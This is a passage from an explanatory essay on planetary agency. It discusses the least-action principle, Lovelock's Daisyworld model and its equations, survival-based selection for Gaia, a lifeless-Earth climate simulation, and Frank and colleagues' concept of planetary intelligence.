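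The action need not be a minimum either. Over more than one full orbit, some paths close to the real one have more action and others have less. Physicists could also flip the sign of the action, so that the ball's flight had the most action instead of the least, and the ball would move the same way. So the supposed goal is as arbitrary as the choice between the rational and anti-rational voles.

An orbiting planet also lacks persistence. If something increased the Earth's speed along its orbit by 1%, the year would become about 11 days longer and stay that way. Some motions in space do correct themselves. The Moon keeps one face towards the Earth, and if something twisted it slightly, tides would eventually bring that face back. But the Moon does this only in the way that a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

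### Gaia and the daisies

In the early 1970s, the chemist James Lovelock and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis. Lovelock and Watson (1982) describe it as the idea that the planet keeps its climate and chemical composition steady. The hypothesis holds that living things actively contribute to this. An early argument for it, described in *Robustness of Gaian Feedbacks to Climate Perturbations* (2019), was that the Sun has become much brighter since the Earth formed, but average temperatures have not changed dramatically.

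Critics, including the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle and the biologist Richard Dawkins, asked how organisms could do this without foresight or planning. According to *Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008), Lovelock invented a model to answer them. *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) set out its equations.

Daisyworld is an imaginary planet whose only living things are black daisies and white daisies. Albedo is the fraction of sunlight a surface reflects. It is 0.25 for black daisies, 0.5 for bare ground and 0.75 for white daisies. Black daisies absorb more sunlight than white ones, so they are warmer. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 °C and can't grow below 5 °C or above 40 °C.

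- **Growth rate:** β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²
- **Change in the area a kind covers:** da/dt = a × (xβ − 0.3)
- **Temperature of a kind of daisy:** T = Tₑ + 20 × (A − albedo of that kind)
- **Temperature of the planet:** σ(Tₑ + 273)⁴ = SL(1 − A)

Here a is the fraction of the planet that one kind of daisy covers, x is the fraction that is bare, and 0.3 is the death rate. Tₑ is the planet's overall temperature, A is its average albedo, and L is the brightness of its sun. S and σ are constants. The last equation means that the planet gives off as much energy as it absorbs.

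When the areas stop changing, xβ must equal 0.3 for both kinds. They compete for the same bare ground, so they must have the same growth rate. The third equation makes black daisies 10 degrees warmer than white ones, so their growth rates are equal only when the black daisies are as far above 22.5 °C as the white ones are below it. As long as both kinds survive, the black daisies therefore settle at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, however bright the sun is.

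We can then use the other equations to find how much of the planet each kind covers.

| Brightness of the sun (L) | Black daisies | White daisies | Temperature with daisies | Temperature without life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55% | 12% | 24.6 °C | 10.6 °C |
| 1.0 | 27% | 40% | 21.8 °C | 26.9 °C |
| 1.2 | 10% | 58% | 20.1 °C | 40.9 °C |

When the sun becomes 50% brighter, a lifeless planet warms by about 30 degrees, while Daisyworld cools by 4.5 degrees because patches of cool white daisies replace patches of warm black ones. This works only within limits. Black and white daisies can't both survive if the sun's relative brightness, L, is below about 0.74 or above about 1.36, and all the daisies die if the sun gets hot enough.

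The model is an answer to the objection about foresight, because each daisy grows only according to its own temperature. Watson and Lovelock point out that nothing in the system physically represents a target temperature, as a thermostat's dial does. But they built in several convenient features: temperature is the only condition that matters, both kinds of daisy prefer the same temperature, and the colour that warms or cools a daisy also warms or cools the planet. They warn that they are not modelling the Earth and call any extrapolation to it "rather tenuous".

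In one version of Daisyworld, white clouds form over the black daisies, so they cool the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies die out, but the black ones still keep the temperature fairly steady. Daisyworld therefore copes with a change similar to replacing a thermostat's heater with a cooler, which would make the thermostat fail.

However, the daisies keep the temperature steady without holding it at a particular value. Growth slows on either side of 22.5 °C, so if daisies keep pushing the temperature one way, they eventually can't spread any further. Suppose there are only white daisies and L is 1.0. The first few daisies live at about 22 °C, which is almost ideal. As they spread, they cool the planet until they are living at about 10 °C and growing at less than half their best rate. If their goal were to stay at a comfortable temperature, they would have stopped spreading. They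 have plasticity and persistence, but they spread in the same way whether it helps or harms them, much as an explosion burns whatever fuel it can reach.

### No rival planets

Dawkins also objected that natural selection could not have produced a planet that regulates itself. Selection gave bacteria their useful rules because bacteria with worse rules left fewer descendants. Selection could do the same for planets only if many planets competed and the well-regulated ones produced copies of themselves. Within a single planet, organisms that used their own resources to improve the air for everyone would leave fewer descendants than neighbours that benefited from the same air without contributing.

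Daisyworld avoids the problem of free riders because the colour that affects the planet also benefits the individual daisy. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that if the daisies' colour can mutate, natural selection can extend the range over which they regulate the temperature. This answer works well where the same trait helps both the organism and the planet, but nothing guarantees that it will. For example, a microbe that gives off a gas as waste gets rid of it whether the gas warms the planet, cools it or poisons it.

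Doolittle later came to argue, in papers published in 2014 and 2017, that selection could work through survival alone, without reproduction. *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) explains that this kind of selection needs only persistence, whereas Darwinian selection needs variation, inheritance and competition. Suppose life exists on 1,000 planets, half of which happen to have stabilising feedbacks. Every hundred million years, life dies out on 10% of the stable planets that still have it and on 50% of the others. After a billion years, about 174 of the stable planets still have life, but on average fewer than one of the others does, even though no planet has competed with another or reproduced.

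A single planet can go through a similar process over time, which *Selection Principles for Gaia* calls sequential selection. Someone who keeps turning over in bed until they are comfortable will spend most of the night in comfortable positions. Similarly, if unstable combinations of species soon collapse and stable ones last, we would expect a planet to be stable most of the time. *Does Gaia Play Dice?* (2023) also discusses a version with memory, in which the planet does not start from nothing after each collapse.

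These replies explain how we could come to live on a well-regulated planet, but they don't show that the planet has a goal. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach without having a goal either. They also make it harder to tell regulation from luck, because people could only have evolved on a planet where life had lasted a long time. *Selection Principles for Gaia* accepts this and says that on these principles Gaia is "a kind of observer effect". To find out whether life regulates the climate, we need to study the mechanisms.

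### The Earth with and without life

*A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) simulates 4.5 billion years of the Earth's history without life. In the model, the sunlight reaching the planet rises from 943 to 1,370 watts per square metre, but the surface stays between about 12 and 24 °C. This is because rock weathers faster when it is warm, and weathering removes the carbon dioxide that volcanoes release. Part of the seabed eventually carries the carbon back into the Earth's interior.

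Clouds are a weak point of the model. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues adjusted them to produce the right final temperature, which left clouds over 8% of the planet instead of the 67% we observe. They also fitted the model to the present Earth, which life has helped to shape. They present their result as a sign that life may not be necessary for a stable climate, but they don't rule out that life makes it more stable. That is a fair reading, and it weakens the case for a living planet as an agent, because life would not be needed to explain the long period of mild temperatures.

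Weathering also fails the causal test. If carbon dioxide cooled the planet instead of warming it, warmth would still speed up weathering and remove carbon dioxide from the air, but this would warm the planet further. Rock would keep weathering in the same way while the climate ran out of control.

Life has sometimes destabilised Earth's climate. Microbes probably changed the early atmosphere enough to set off the first global ice age. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues mention plankton that use up the nutrients at the ocean's surface and leave large areas almost barren, as well as the warming that humans are causing now. But they also describe earlier simulations in which microbes stabilised the climate and kept some planets from reaching uninhabitable temperatures.

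*A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) replies that catastrophes are part of the process. If stable periods end in collapses but grow longer over time, a few disasters are not evidence against Gaia. The prediction that stable periods lengthen is reasonable, but it is hard to test on one planet that has had only a few global catastrophes. The argument could also be used to explain away any disaster after it happens.

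A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as success for a planet. About 2.5 billion years ago, bacteria added oxygen to the air, which was poisonous to many organisms then alive but made animals possible. We can ask what a single bacterium needs to stay alive. But the living things on a planet have conflicting needs, and the planet will continue whether or not anything lives on it.

### Planetary intelligence

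In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) ask whether a planet could be intelligent. They define planetary intelligence as gaining and using collective knowledge on the scale of a planet, in a way that becomes part of how the planet's systems work. They acknowledge that people usually apply the word "knowledge" to individuals, and want to find out in what sense it can apply to a planet.

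They describe four stages that a planet with life might go through.

| Stage | What happens | When on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Life exists but has little influence on the planet | Before about 2.5 billion years ago |
| Mature biosphere | Life strongly affects the air, oceans and rock, and may help to stabilise them | After that |
| Immature technosphere | Technology changes the planet in ways nobody intended | Now |
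| Mature technosphere | A civilisation deliberately keeps itself and the biosphere going | Not yet |

They suggest that a planet would need five properties to be intelligent.

- **Emergence:** the planet as a whole behaves in ways that we couldn't predict from its parts alone.
- **Networks:** information flows between its living and non-living systems. For instance, the genes of microbes control reactions that change the air.
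- **Meaningful information:** some of this information matters to the system, as a sugar gradient matters to a bacterium.
- **Complex adaptation:** many partly independent parts produce large patterns that influence the parts in turn, and boundaries within the system respond to signals.
- **Self-production:** the system creates the conditions it needs to continue.

A lifeless planet might have as much oxygen as Earth, but Frank and colleagues say its oxygen could not act as a signal, because nothing there would use it as one. They suggest that the ozone layer might be a simple boundary of the biosphere, a little like a cell's membrane. The layer forms from oxygen that life produces, and it protects life from ultraviolet light. They admit that such examples are highly speculative.

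They think the Earth today has the first four properties to a considerable degree but lacks the fifth, because our technology damages the systems it relies on. They cite a simple model of a civilisation on an Earth-like planet, in which burning fuel first helps the population grow and then heats the planet, so that the population halves within three centuries. They conclude that the Earth has less planetary intelligence now than it had before people built a technological civilisation. This result is unusual for a theory of intelligence, and it is some evidence that they did not simply put humans at the top.

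An essay in Inference argues that the idea is still too human-centred. It says that organisms have so many ways of staying alive that putting them on a single scale of intelligence loses most of what matters, and asks whether an atmosphere with oxygen is smarter than one without. It also objects that individuals age and die after they mature, and species eventually disappear, whereas the mature technosphere seems to last indefinitely. If such civilisations are common and last for billions of years, it is also surprising that we have found no sign of them. The essay calls the proposal an "adaptive useful fiction", a myth that people may need in order to survive.

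Frank and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, but they anticipated some of these objections in their paper. They suggest that a civilisation living within its planet's limits might be hard to detect from far away, which would partly explain why we haven't found one. The objection about ageing is not decisive, because the biosphere has lasted for billions of years while species came and went, and a technosphere might likewise outlast the species that built it. The objection to a single scale is stronger, because although Frank and colleagues list five properties, they still arrange planets in one sequence that ends with a civilisation much like the one we would want to become.

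### Whose goal is a sustainable planet?

Part of Frank and colleagues' standard does not depend on human interests. A system that detects its own effects and changes its behaviour in order to persist could exist on a planet with no people, and a scientist of another species could look for one. But their examples of maturity include greening deserts, deflecting asteroids and perhaps extending the life of a star. We recognise these as goals because people want them. Greening deserts would destroy the habitat of an organism that lives only there.

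They acknowledge that their concept is partly "aspirational", and ask for whom a civilisation should be sustainable. Their standard, like Chollet's range of human tasks, is a human choice, and they make it openly. It is sensible for people who want civilisation to last, but as a test for intelligence on other planets, it would miss a biosphere that regulated itself very well and never built anything.

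Even when a response serves a goal, the goal may not be the planet's. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists discovered that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. They would not have done so if CFCs had been harmless, so this response passes the causal test, unlike the daisies and the weathering rock. But the system that passes is a group of people and governments acting on the planet. Frank and colleagues call the agreement only a "nascent" example of planetary intelligence because individuals and governments made the decisions locally. For much the same reason, they would not count control by a benevolent dictator either.

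We could count the planet as the agent only by drawing the boundary around the people, the other organisms and the air together, and we would still explain the change by what the people learned. Including the rest of the planet would be like including the mouse's cage when we explain how the mouse found the cheese.

### Too slow to notice

People tend to attribute more mind to things that move at about their own speed, so our feeling that a planet is not an agent is poor evidence that it isn't one. According to Frank and colleagues, the feedbacks in a mature biosphere take from decades to millions of years. A film of the Earth's history that ran at a million years per second would last about 75 minutes. When volcanoes added excess carbon dioxide to the air, weathering would remove most of it within about a second. Watching this, we might well feel that the planet was looking after itself.

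The orbit and the weathering would not show agency at any speed. However fast we played the film, a displaced planet would not return to its old orbit, and rock would weather the same way even if carbon dioxide had the opposite effect on temperature. Our judgment that these systems lack agency is a finding because it is based on what they would do, not on how fast they do it.

We can be less sure about life as a whole. A mouse needs time to learn that the ice has changed before we can test whether it adapts, and we don't know how long a biosphere would need. If it takes ten million years, nobody can run the experiment. Researchers can only search the rock record for times when the effects of living things changed, and check whether life later changed in a way that restored the earlier conditions. They have one planet to study, and much of its oldest rock is gone. There is no good evidence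 that the biosphere is an agent, but that is partly because such evidence would be very hard to get.

An observer who lived at the speed of the film would have the opposite problem with us. The damage to the ozone layer and its recovery would take about a ten-thousandth of a second and look like a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. The observer would have to slow the film down to discover that anyone had meant to repair the ozone layer.
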